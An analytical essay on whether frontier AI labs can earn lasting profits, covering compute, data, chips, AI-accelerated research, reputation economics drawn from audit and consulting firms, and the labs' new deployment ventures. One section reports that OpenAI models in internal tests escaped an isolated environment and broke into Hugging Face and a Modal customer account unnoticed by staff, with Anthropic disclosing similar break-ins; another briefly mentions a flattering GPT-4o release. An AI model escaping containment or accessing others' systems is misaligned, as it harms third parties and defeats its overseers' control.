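Much therefore depends on how much of the research a follower has to repeat. Goldstein and Salib think it can get by with far less, partly because better methods halve the cost of training a model of any given ability about every eight months. But a lab six months behind still pays about 60% of the leader's bill, and the cost falls to an eighth only after two years. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. About 21 months after its release, DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, which easily beat GPT-4. The eight-month trend would predict about $16 million. Either DeepSeek did much better than the trend or its figure covers fewer costs, and critics have pointed out that it excludes the research behind the model.

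Their other reason is that a model's performance rises slowly with computing power. If a thousandfold increase in computing doubles performance, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing reaches 79% of the leader's performance, and a lab with half reaches 93%. Patel's figures for China are consistent with this. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the leading Chinese labs other than ByteDance have 100–200 megawatts in total, and that their models are not far behind those of American labs with gigawatts. A model that is 93% as good may be enough for a customer with ordinary work, but the leader still has the customers who need the better model.

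Goldstein and Salib use a scenario to show how little profit AI companies might make. By 2045, after two decades of 10% annual growth, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, together about 6% of the world economy. Competition holds their margins to 1%, about what American grocery stores earn, so each makes $100 billion. Goldstein and Salib present this as possible, not likely. The companies would probably fail the moat test, because a $100 billion profit doesn't cover a 10% cost of capital for any firm that has invested more than $1 trillion.

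Goldstein and Salib accept that about four firms dominate the top of the market, and think this may be healthy. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed that firms innovate most when they face competition but can still profit from a new product. A lead of a few months could work like a very short patent. Goldstein and Salib's case is therefore much stronger against a single monopolist than against a small group that earns good profits from each new model.

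### Data from users

Morningstar's analysts believe the leading labs are building two moats, one of which depends on usage. Kothari (2026), in *Here’s How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Building Economic Moats*, describes a loop in which people use a model, the lab learns from their interactions, and the next model attracts more users. The main example is coding, where programmers' work in OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code leaves a record that the labs can use to improve the models and the tools around them. Other users benefit only if the lab turns that data into a better product, whereas a new member on Facebook directly makes the service more useful to friends.

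The loop is weakest among business customers, who bring in much of the revenue. Contracts with large employers often stop a lab from training on their staff's conversations, and Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. Partly for this reason, the labs appear to rely heavily on outside suppliers for practice tasks and test environments, known in the industry as "AI gyms". Kothari concedes that if those suppliers own the most valuable training material and sell it to every lab, the argument about data is weaker than it looks, and Morningstar would revisit it.

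Goldstein and Salib think user data has already lost most of its importance. Until late 2024, labs improved their models mainly by training on more human writing. They now depend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever produced the right answers. Progress then comes from engineers who design good problems. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute the major recent gains to putting more computing into this kind of training. Giving too much weight to what users like can even make a model worse, as in April 2025, when OpenAI had to deal with a version of GPT-4o that flattered people.

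Judging by the rankings, sheer volume of use doesn't seem to matter much either. ChatGPT has a far larger audience than Claude, yet Claude had the top-scoring model in November. Most ChatGPT users also leave little to learn from. Evans notes that, by OpenAI's own data, 80% of them sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Records from a much smaller number of programmers may be worth more, which would give Anthropic and OpenAI an advantage over firms without a popular coding tool, but not over each other.

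### Cheaper computing

In Bertrand's price war, the seller with the lowest costs wins. If one lab can serve a million tokens for $1 and its rival needs $2, the first lab can charge $1.99 and keep the whole market for as long as the difference lasts. Kothari expects the biggest labs to gain this kind of cost advantage from more efficient models, their own chips and discounts on multi-year computing contracts.

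OpenAI is designing a chip with the chipmaker Broadcom, and Anthropic is developing Amazon's Trainium chip with Amazon, according to State of the Future's *The House/Fab Always Wins*. A lab that designs model and chip together can shape each to suit the other. Patel argues in Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x* that many separate improvements can multiply into a hundredfold gain, which would take about seven doublings. He also says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differ enough in structure to suit different hardware, which could make the gains harder for a rival to copy.

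These savings would protect large labs from small ones, but less so from Google, which has its own chips and sells some of them to Anthropic. State of the Future also counts nine companies that design AI chips and only one, TSMC, that makes them. Every lab with its own chip therefore depends on TSMC, which is raising its prices.

Patel makes a bolder argument about scale, which is that the leading labs outbid everyone else for machines. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that anyone can download an open-weight model and earn more than the $10–15 million a year that a megawatt of computing costs. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt, so it can pay far more. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the AI computing added worldwide in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. If the trend continues, they will control most of the world's usable computing by the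 end of 2028.

The owners of the machines have noticed what a megawatt is worth to Anthropic. SpaceX, which builds data centres before it has customers for them, has rented computing to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million per megawatt. On Patel's 60/40 split, a lab runs 1.5 megawatts of research and development for every megawatt that serves customers, so what it can afford is less than $50 million suggests:

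| Yearly price of a megawatt | Cost of 2.5 megawatts | Revenue from the one that serves customers | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.5 million | $31 million | $50 million | $19 million |
| $20 million | $50 million | $50 million | nothing |
| $40 million | $100 million | $50 million | loss of $50 million |

Salaries and sales costs would make every row worse. But no lab pays the top price for all of its machines. Patel expects most computing to cost less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027, because most builders must sign up a customer before they can borrow, though he also expects suppliers to keep raising prices, memory makers quickly and TSMC slowly. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* similarly argues that most of the gains will go to hardware makers and to firms that put the models to work, rather than to the labs. The labs could end up with most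 of the world's computing and still have to pay out most of what they earn from it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do AI research, the lab with the best model improves fastest, and a small lead might grow into a large one. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's business plan depends on this. Kothari sees an early form of it in how quickly the labs now release products, since they use their own models to write code and run research.

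Suppose two labs do the same research at the same pace, and one is two months ahead. Suppose also that at a certain level of ability, a lab's AI doubles the speed of its research. The leader reaches that level first and does four months' worth of work in the next two. Then the follower reaches it and speeds up too. The gap is now four months of research at the old pace, twice what it was. But because the follower also works at double speed, it still needs only two months to get to where the leader is now.

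In this example, self-improvement makes the lead more valuable without making it last longer. Customers see a bigger difference between the two models, so the leader can charge more, but the follower still reaches every level two months later. For the delay to grow, the leader would have to use its head start to get something the follower lacks, such as the money to outbid it for machines. It could also keep its best model to itself. Patel suggests that in a period of very fast progress a lab might hold a model back for six months, which would help its researchers but bring in no money from customers. A lab that sells its best model lets its rivals use it too. Meta, which trains competing models, was at one point rumoured to account for as much as 10% of Anthropic's business.

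The labs' own reports from autumn 2026 are mixed on how much AI is speeding up their research. OpenAI estimated in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in October in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The lab credited the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's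 leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

OpenAI's figures count tasks, and doing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean making faster progress. DeepMind looked at progress itself and found a steady trend, though the interview suggests this may have changed within weeks. Even a real speed-up would probably favour several firms rather than just one. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Anthropic and Google can spend that much on each researcher, but a small lab can't.

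### Staying ahead instead of defending a position

Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts most of the commodity argument, including that any given model loses its premium within months and that developers choose between models largely on cost. But Nicolas argues that a lab doesn't need to defend a model, because it can release a better one before the old premium disappears. Anthropic and OpenAI typically release a new leading model every eight weeks, while open models take about twice as long to catch up.

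The main evidence comes from OpenRouter, where closed models cost 4.3 times as much per token as open ones in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much by October. Three in ten paid tokens and 72% of spending still went to closed models. Buyers wouldn't pay that much more if the two kinds were interchangeable.

The ratio of closed to open prices has grown, but the gap in dollars has shrunk, and labs pay for training in dollars. In January a million tokens cost $1.21 from closed models and $0.28 from open ones. By October the prices were $0.52 and $0.084, so the gap had fallen from 93 cents to 44. Meanwhile open models' share of tokens rose from 32% to 70%. These figures imply that the closed labs' share of spending fell from about 90% to 72%, and that they took in less money than before unless total volume on OpenRouter grew more than fivefold, which it may have. OpenRouter's customers can also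 switch more easily than most, and part of the fall in price may come from buyers choosing smaller closed models. But the figures don't show that the premium is funding research any better than before.

What happens when a lab's models fall behind gives the essay better support. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several Opus releases, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. The slowdown suggests that customers were buying quality and not only a name. If so, a lab that depends on being ahead has to win again every few months, and its past wins help only if they give it money, data or tools that its rivals lack.

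### Who has joined and left the frontier

Google and OpenAI both lost their early leads. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by 2017, and Goldstein and Salib call the company the obvious candidate for a monopoly at that time, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. OpenAI had a large lead with GPT-4 in 2023, and by November 2024, sixteen labs had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4.

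Meta's case suggests that a rich company that falls behind can recover, at least partly. Evans wrote in February 2026 that Meta had fallen behind the frontier for the time being. On 12 October, Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, 21 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 and slightly behind the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. Muse Wonder Full may be stronger.

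xAI's experience suggests that computing power alone is not enough to lead. Its owner, SpaceX, has so many machines that it rents them to rivals, yet Elon Musk said in November that xAI's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. But newer models overtook Opus 5.5 within a week, so the leaders will probably be further ahead by the time Grok 5 passes it.

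SpaceX rented out machines to labs that could earn more from them, which fits Patel's argument. But he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that only Meta and SpaceX could plausibly take third place behind OpenAI and Anthropic, because they can build data centres without first securing a customer. He left out Google, whose best model in November was much closer to the leaders than Meta's.

So far, a small group of labs seems to lead with rivals close behind, and the order within the group keeps changing. Spending is concentrating faster than ability. According to Nicolas, Anthropic and OpenAI together take 86% of what companies spend on AI, up from 67% a year earlier. A financial crash could shrink the group further. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like the one that followed the railway boom could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act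 first. The buyers would be the firms that still had cash, possibly Google or Amazon, regardless of how good their models were.

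## How do consulting, audit and law firms profit from reputation, and would the same work for AI labs?

No frontier lab has yet kept a lead that its closest rivals couldn't close. Consulting, audit and law firms never had such a lead either, so they may be a more useful precedent for the labs than companies that did. They sell work that their rivals could also do, and they hire from the same universities.

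No single author has worked out the comparison with AI labs in full, but several have argued for parts of it. Narayanan and Kapur, who come closest to the economics, speculate that companies may come to choose AI for judgment-heavy work by reputation, as they choose lawyers and consultants, because they can't measure the quality. Forgepoint Capital's *Why OpenAI and Anthropic Are Building the New Accenture* compares the labs' new services arms with the big consultancies, and argues that the labs can attract AI engineers with shares and pay that Accenture and Deloitte may struggle to match. The newsletter writer mtrajan, in *Why the Model Labs Became IT Services*, describes lab engineers sitting down with hospital staff to build their tools and calls it a consulting engagement, "word for word". These last two pieces cover what the labs now do for customers, but don't explain how a good reputation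 would pay for training.

Other writers use comparisons in which reputation matters less. In *This is why we can't have nice things*, Benn Stancil compares a frontier model to a big-budget film, which is expensive to make, earns a fortune for about a month and then becomes just another old release. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* compares star researchers' pay with that of professional athletes.

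### Work that buyers can't check

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. Shoppers can inspect clothes before they pay, and they can judge a wine once they have drunk it. But after a car repair, the owner may never learn whether the mechanic replaced a part that was still good. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named this last type credence goods in 1973. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) defines them as goods and services where an expert knows more than the customer about the quality the customer needs.

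An expert who knows more than the client can do too little, do too much or charge for work that never happened. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. Legal, audit and consulting work carries similar risks. A company that follows a consultant's strategy never finds out how it would have done with a different one.

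Some AI work is hard for buyers to judge. They can check much of the code that labs sell by testing it, but a market analysis can read well and be wrong, and the customer may not notice for years. Customers also can't easily check how many tokens they should be billed for. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider has the means and the incentive to overstate the count, especially if it is a small firm with little reputation to lose. Stancil asks whether anyone would even know if Anthropic cut the price of Fable and quietly sent the requests to a server running the open-weight Kimi.

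Dulleck and colleagues found that a well-known name did little to protect buyers in such a market, though it might reassure them. In their experiment with 936 participants, each seller learned whether a buyer needed the cheap service or the expensive one, while the buyer knew only the prices. The researchers varied whether sellers had to deliver a service good enough for the buyer's need, whether they had to charge for what they delivered, whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether buyers could choose among several sellers. Making sellers liable for inadequate service helped a great deal, but letting buyers recognise past sellers made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers who weren't liable still often delivered too little.

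The buyers in this experiment knew only how a seller had treated them, which is a weaker kind of reputation than a famous name, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result. In earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where buyers could judge quality after the purchase, reputation improved the service just as much when buyers saw only their own history with a seller as when they saw everyone's. Reputation seems to work when customers can eventually judge the quality of what they bought.

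### How a good name supports a higher price

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a firm honest if no court could enforce its promises. In their model, buyers learn the quality only after paying, and they tell one another, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. This doesn't deter a firm that sells at cost, because it earns nothing on future sales and so loses nothing when they stop. The price has to be high enough to make those sales worth keeping. Klein and Leffler compare the extra money buyers pay to "protection money", and they credit Adam Smith with an early version of the idea. Smith thought that society paid goldsmiths, doctors and lawyers well partly because it had to trust them.

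Carl Shapiro worked out how large the premium must be. His 1980 working paper *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* preceded a journal article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Call the price p, the cost of good work c, the cost of poor work c₀ and the interest rate per period r. A firm with a good name can charge p, do poor work once and leave the market with p − c₀. Or it can do good work in every period and earn p − c each time, starting now, which is worth (p − c) × (1 + r)/r today. Honesty pays if

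(p − c) × (1 + r)/r ≥ p − c₀

and rearranging this gives the lowest price at which a firm stays honest:

p = c + r(c − c₀)

If good work costs $100, poor work costs $60 and the interest rate is 10% a year, a firm must charge at least $104 for honest work to pay as well as cheating. At that price, cheating brings in $44 immediately, while honest work earns $4 a year, which is worth $44 today if it continues indefinitely. At $103, cheating brings in $43 and honest work is worth only $33, so the firm cheats. Buyers who understand this won't trust anyone who offers good work for less than $104. Sellers therefore can't undercut each other until the price reaches cost, as they do in Bertrand's price war, because a price below $104 drives customers away.

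The premium depends on how quickly customers notice poor work. Shapiro's paper includes versions of the formula for long delays and for faults that buyers may miss, and they give these prices for the same $100 job:

| When buyers discover poor work | Lowest price at which the firm stays honest |
|---|---|
| Within a month, if they buy monthly | $100.32 |
| After one year | $104 |
| After five years | $124 |
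| Each year they have a 10% chance of noticing | $140 |
| Each year they have a 1% chance of noticing | $500 |

Reputation is worth most to a firm whose mistakes take years to come out. But the price needed to keep such a firm honest can exceed what customers will pay. Few would pay $500 for a $100 job, and most would do without it or settle for poor work at $60. If buyers never notice poor work, no price is high enough to keep the firm honest. So the theory fits work that is hard to judge much better than work that is impossible to judge.

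### Why the premium is not a moat

A newcomer has to build its reputation at a loss. At first buyers expect poor work and pay the going price for it, $60, while the firm spends $100 doing the job well, so it loses $40. From the next year it can charge $104 and earn $4 a year indefinitely. At 10% interest, those future profits are worth $40 when the firm starts, which just covers the initial loss. An established firm looks profitable because its current accounts show the $4 a year but not the earlier $40 loss. Its return on that $40 is 10%, the same as its cost of capital, so it fails the moat test.

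Klein and Leffler reach the same result with a different argument. Firms can't cut their prices without alarming customers, so they compete by spending money on things that would be worthless if they lost their good name, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending uses up the excess profit and reassures buyers, who can see what the firm has at stake. A law firm's marble lobby may serve the same purpose.

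These results assume free entry at the same cost for every firm. OpenAI probably spent little to become well known, because ChatGPT became famous within weeks of its release in 2022 with little advertising. If a rival now had to spend tens of billions of dollars to become as well known, OpenAI could earn far more than a normal return on what it originally spent. Rivals that already have established names, such as Google, wouldn't have to spend that much.

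Competition between close rivals could also erode the premium. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, points out that Klein and Leffler rule out competition for market share by assumption. In her account, a firm can win customers from its rivals by charging less if it can still credibly promise good work. Several AI labs already have trusted names and might do this.

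### What professional firms earn, and why

The best measurements of what a firm's name is worth come from auditing. *Auditor Brand Name Reputations and Industry Specializations* (Craswell, Francis and Taylor, 1995) analysed the audit fees of 1,484 listed Australian companies. After allowing for differences between clients, it estimated that the eight largest audit firms charged around 30% more than smaller ones, and that those specialising in a client's industry charged a further 34%. The extra fees may not all have been profit, since large firms may do more work and pay their staff more. It is also uncertain whether clients got better audits. When Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011) compared the large firms' clients with similar clients of smaller firms, most of the apparent difference in quality disappeared.

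Auditors and lawyers also benefit from rules that restrict competition. A listed company must buy an audit, and only licensed firms can provide it. In nearly every American state, only lawyers can own a law firm, so an outside investor can't simply finance a new competitor. Law firms' profits per lawyer have grown by nearly 54% since 2019, according to a report from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession that also discusses these ownership rules. Part of what looks like a return on reputation may be a return on these restrictions, whereas selling access to a model requires no professional licence.

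Consulting is a closer match for AI labs because anyone can set up as a consultant. Accenture, the largest listed firm, had an operating margin of 14.8% on revenue of $64.9 billion in its 2024 financial year, which is healthy but much lower than a successful software company's. India's Tata Consultancy Services, which is less famous in Western boardrooms, had a margin of about 24%, mainly because its wages are lower. Among listed firms, at least, low wages seem to raise margins as much as prestige does.

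The partners who own a private firm can become rich on ordinary margins because each of them profits from the work of many employees. David Maister, a consultant to such firms, put this into a formula in *Managing the Professional Service Firm* (1993):

profit per partner = margin × fees per head × staff per partner

A firm with a 30% margin, annual fees of $300,000 per head and ten staff per partner makes $900,000 per partner. With five staff per partner, it would make $450,000. Reputation lets the firm charge senior prices for work that junior staff mostly do, and it brings in enough work to keep ten of them busy for each partner. The $900,000 overstates the return to reputation, however, because partners work too. If a partner could earn $600,000 as an employee elsewhere, only $300,000 is economic profit.

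The formula also shows how the labs' own products could reduce these firms' profits. ProMarket's *AI Is Coming for the Economic Consulting Industry* (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Code can write and run a whole data analysis in under an hour, work that would otherwise go to junior staff. It argues that firms are already replacing people with AI and cites Charles River Associates, whose consultant headcount fell 5.8% in its 2024 financial year. That example is weak, because the year ended before Claude Code went on sale. But if clients do stop paying for juniors' hours, partners will need higher fees or margins to earn as much as before, and the business model the labs are supposed to copy will be worth less.

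### Protection from blame

A well-known consulting firm can also be worth paying for because the chief executive can blame it if the project fails. Executives have long said that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM, and Kritik Bakis' *The Consulting Crash Is Coming* applies the saying to McKinsey.

Suppose a famous supplier and an unknown one each have a 5% chance of failing. A manager who picks the unknown one expects to lose $400,000 in future pay if it fails. With the famous one, the expected loss would be $100,000, because colleagues will agree that it was a reasonable choice. Picking the famous supplier is therefore worth 5% × $300,000 = $15,000 to the manager. But the company pays the bill, so the manager may accept a price $200,000 higher, and the supplier can profit from its name without doing better work.

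AI suppliers can offer this protection too. A manager whose AI project fails is safer if they chose OpenAI than if they chose an unknown start-up or a free Chinese model. But Anthropic, Google and Microsoft offer much the same protection, so it may shield these companies from outside competitors without letting any of them charge more than the others. The protection is also weaker than a professional firm's. Lenders and investors can rely on a law firm's signed opinion or an auditor's signature, and they have a basis for suing if the firm was careless. The labs' standard terms generally tell customers to check the output and limit what they can claim if it is wrong. In the credence-goods experiment, liability helped buyers much more than reputation did, which suggests that this difference matters.

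### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms in the world, with about 85,000 staff and $9.3 billion in revenue in 2001. Enron, an energy company that collapsed that year after hiding its debts, had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000. That was less than 1% of the firm's revenue, so by Klein and Leffler's reasoning Andersen should not have risked its reputation to keep the account. But the partners who dealt with Enron in Houston had much more to gain from keeping it than the firm as a whole did. The people who decide whether to risk a firm's reputation may bear only a small part of the loss.

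In January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed American companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

Researchers disagree about how much of the damage to Arthur Andersen came from lost trust. Chaney and Philipich, in *Shredded Reputation* (2002), found that shares in Andersen's other clients fell in the three days after the firm admitted shredding Enron documents, which suggests investors had come to doubt those companies' accounts too. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) argued that other news at the time could explain much of the fall. The indictment also threatened Andersen's right to practice, which gave clients a legal reason to leave.

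After a scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen, most of its clients moved to the other four large audit firms, which still dominate the audits of big companies. Being a big audit firm remained an advantage. A frontier lab could fail in the same way, with its customers moving to the two or three other labs they had already heard of.

### How well the comparison fits

The largest difference is that buyers can check much of what a lab sells by looking at public tests or running the same request through several models in an afternoon. Businesses also buy from a lab every day, so the relevant rows of the table are the ones where customers soon find out how good the product is.

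Suppose a lab spends $2 to serve a million tokens but could secretly serve a cheaper model for 50 cents, and customers have only a 10% chance of noticing each month. At 10% annual interest, Shapiro's formula gives a premium of about 12 cents per million tokens to keep the lab honest. The illustrative lab that spent $10 billion on training and sold a billion such units a month would collect $120 million a month from this premium, and would need almost seven years to recover the cost of a single model. These numbers are invented, but the reason for the shortfall is general. A reputation premium depends on what the seller could save by cheating, which is unrelated to the cost of training a model.

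If companies give AI agents harder projects that last for months, with no test at the end to show whether the result was good, those companies will be much more like a consultancy's clients. This is the best argument for comparing AI labs with consulting, audit and law firms, but it is mostly about the future. In the autumn of 2026, the labs earned a large part of their income from coding, where faults show up fairly soon.

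Klein and Leffler's paper gives two more reasons to expect a small premium. A growing firm has more future sales to lose, so it needs a smaller premium on each, and the leading labs are growing very fast. Equipment that a firm couldn't resell also deters cheating, because the firm would lose it along with its customers. A lab that has sunk billions into training doesn't need high prices to convince buyers that it has something to lose.

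Maister's formula has no term for capital because his firms barely needed any. Accenture spent about $0.5 billion on property and equipment in its 2024 financial year, less than 1% of its revenue, so a 15% margin is plenty for its shareholders. Kirkland & Ellis, the highest-grossing law firm in the world, is reportedly spending around $500 million over three to four years to build its own AI, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. By Dylan Patel's estimate, a single training run for Anthropic's Mythos would have cost up to about that much, and the run was a small part of the lab's research bill. Anthropic's spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

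The labs' reputations are also young. Stancil accepts that habit and reputation can become very deep moats, but thinks early habits are easy to break. When Anthropic tried to remove Fable from its flat-rate coding plans, customers began looking at OpenAI's rival product, Codex, and Anthropic backed down. Clients of an established law firm also complain about its fees, but they can seldom try a substitute so quickly.

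### What IBM's move into services shows

Narayanan and Kapur cite IBM as a company that escaped falling hardware prices by selling services, and eventually sold its personal-computer business to China's Lenovo. IBM lost $8.1 billion in 1993. Its new chief executive, Louis Gerstner, kept the company together and expanded its business of running and integrating customers' computer systems. In 2002 IBM bought the consulting arm of the audit firm PwC for about $3.5 billion. By then services brought in more money than hardware.

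IBM's name and long relationships with large companies gave it access to customers that a new firm would have needed years to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic look more like the new firm in this respect. Gerstner also wrote in his memoir, *Who Says Elephants Can't Dance?* (2002), that the services business had to be willing to recommend competitors' products when they suited the customer better. The labs' consulting ventures would find that difficult because they exist largely to get customers using the lab's own models. An adviser who always recommends the same supplier is less useful to a client, particularly when the best model changes every few months.

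Services rescued IBM but didn't make it very profitable. From 2012 its revenue fell for 22 quarters in a row as customers moved to cloud computing. In 2021 it spun off Kyndryl, the money-losing business that ran customers' systems. In 2024 IBM's consulting division had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work) of about 27%, compared with more than 80% for its software division. If the labs follow the same path, services may earn them customers and some income, but the high margins will have to come from products they can sell many times over.

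### Did the 2026 break-ins cost the labs any customers?

The theory of reputation predicts that customers will punish a firm for bad conduct, and security incidents at AI labs in 2026 offer a test of that prediction. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff hadn't directed the attack and didn't know about it for several days. The models had also got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). By late September, OpenAI had told "dozens of third parties" that its models might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services, as the AI critic Marcus noted in *OpenAI’s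 security fiasco explodes* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed break-ins of its own by then, and SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* considers both companies' incidents from the perspective of corporate security chiefs.

The incidents did hurt OpenAI, which slowed the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and full records of what the agents had done, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, the Los Angeles Times reported.

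Competitors also took advantage of the moment. Perrigo reports that dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source security tools, days after many of them had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed the letter later, but Anthropic didn't. If the alliance makes businesses more comfortable with open-weight models, it could lower the labs' prices more than the scandal itself.

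Nobody seems to have documented a business leaving a lab because of the break-ins, and the public figures suggest that any effect was small. ChatGPT still had more than 1 billion weekly users at the end of August, and OpenAI raised its top price in September. Anthropic had a slower third quarter, but that was probably at least partly because its models compared poorly with its rivals'. This evidence is weak, because rapid growth can hide many departures and companies on annual contracts may not have had a chance to leave yet. Neither lab had listed shares in July, so there was no share price from which to judge investors' expectations.

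Share prices have measured the punishment well in other cases. When the tyre maker Bridgestone recalled defective Firestone tyres in 2000, it lost about $7 billion in market value, roughly nine times the direct cost of the recall and lawsuits, according to Klein's encyclopedia entry *Brand Names*. Drivers had reason to think that their own tyres might fail. The victims of the AI break-ins were mostly outsiders, and a bank that uses ChatGPT to draft letters has little reason to expect worse letters because of what happened to Hugging Face. Similarly, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, which suggests that their customers hardly reacted.

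A harder test would be an agent that damaged its own customer's systems. Customers would then have the same reason to leave as Firestone's did, but they might have nowhere better to go if every leading lab had a similar record.

The clearest sign in 2026 that a lab can lose users over its conduct was a sharp rise in ChatGPT uninstalls after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026). Fortune took this to suggest that trust in the brand matters to AI users. But deleting a free app is easy, and uninstall counts don't show how many of those people came back or had ever paid.

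## What have the labs' own consulting ventures shown so far?

In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a company that sends engineers into other businesses to get AI working there. These ventures test the comparison with consulting firms in practice, since they charge fees, hire staff and have clients who can leave. But the record covers only seven months, and most of the reported results come from the labs, their investors or companies those investors have a stake in.

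### What the engineers do

OpenAI (2026) says a typical project at its venture, the OpenAI Deployment Company, starts with a diagnosis of where AI could be most useful to the client. The client's managers and the venture's forward-deployed engineers then choose a few workflows to begin with. The engineers work on site, designing, building and testing a system that connects OpenAI's models to the client's data, software and internal controls, until staff can rely on it every day.

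Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices whose clinicians lose hours each day to notes, billing codes and requests for insurers' approval. Engineers work with the clinicians and IT staff to build tools that fit the way they already work. Anthropic also promises long-term support. Every note the tools process consumes tokens, so a successful project creates a customer who pays regularly.

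OpenAI already had an in-house group doing this work. Its teams have one to five engineers and stay for months or years, according to 赵's Wallstreetcn article *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk when one of these engineers joined the project and proposed a new design, in which some AI agents check the work of others. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. That is a large improvement, but a person still needs to check a tool that is wrong one time in five. BBVA is also an investor in the Deployment Company, so it isn't a neutral source.

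### How the labs set up their ventures

OpenAI controls the Deployment Company and owns most of it. The venture launched with more than $4 billion and 19 partners, led by the private equity firm TPG. Investors include the consultancies McKinsey and Bain & Company and the IT-services group Capgemini. Bain Capital, a separate investment firm, also took part. The venture got its first engineers by buying other firms. Tomoro, which had worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic, brought about 150. The purchase of Northslope took the total into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*.

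According to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet* (2026), OpenAI has guaranteed the private equity investors a return of 17.5% a year for five years. This is the deal's most unusual term, and OpenAI's announcement didn't mention it. OpenAI put in $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion. If the investors supplied all $4 billion at the start and the venture earned nothing, the guarantee would cost OpenAI $700 million a year.

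Companies don't normally promise investors a 17.5% return if they only need money. If OpenAI could have raised the same sum at 10%, the extra 7.5 points would come to $300 million a year, and part of that is probably the price of access to customers. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so it would be paying up to $150,000 a year for each business, or up to $1.5 million for each customer if one in ten signed up. OpenAI would pay this only if the venture's own profits fell short, and the investors may also want a high return in case OpenAI can't honour the promise. Even so, a lab that has to offer terms like these is buying its distribution, and a richer rival could offer more.

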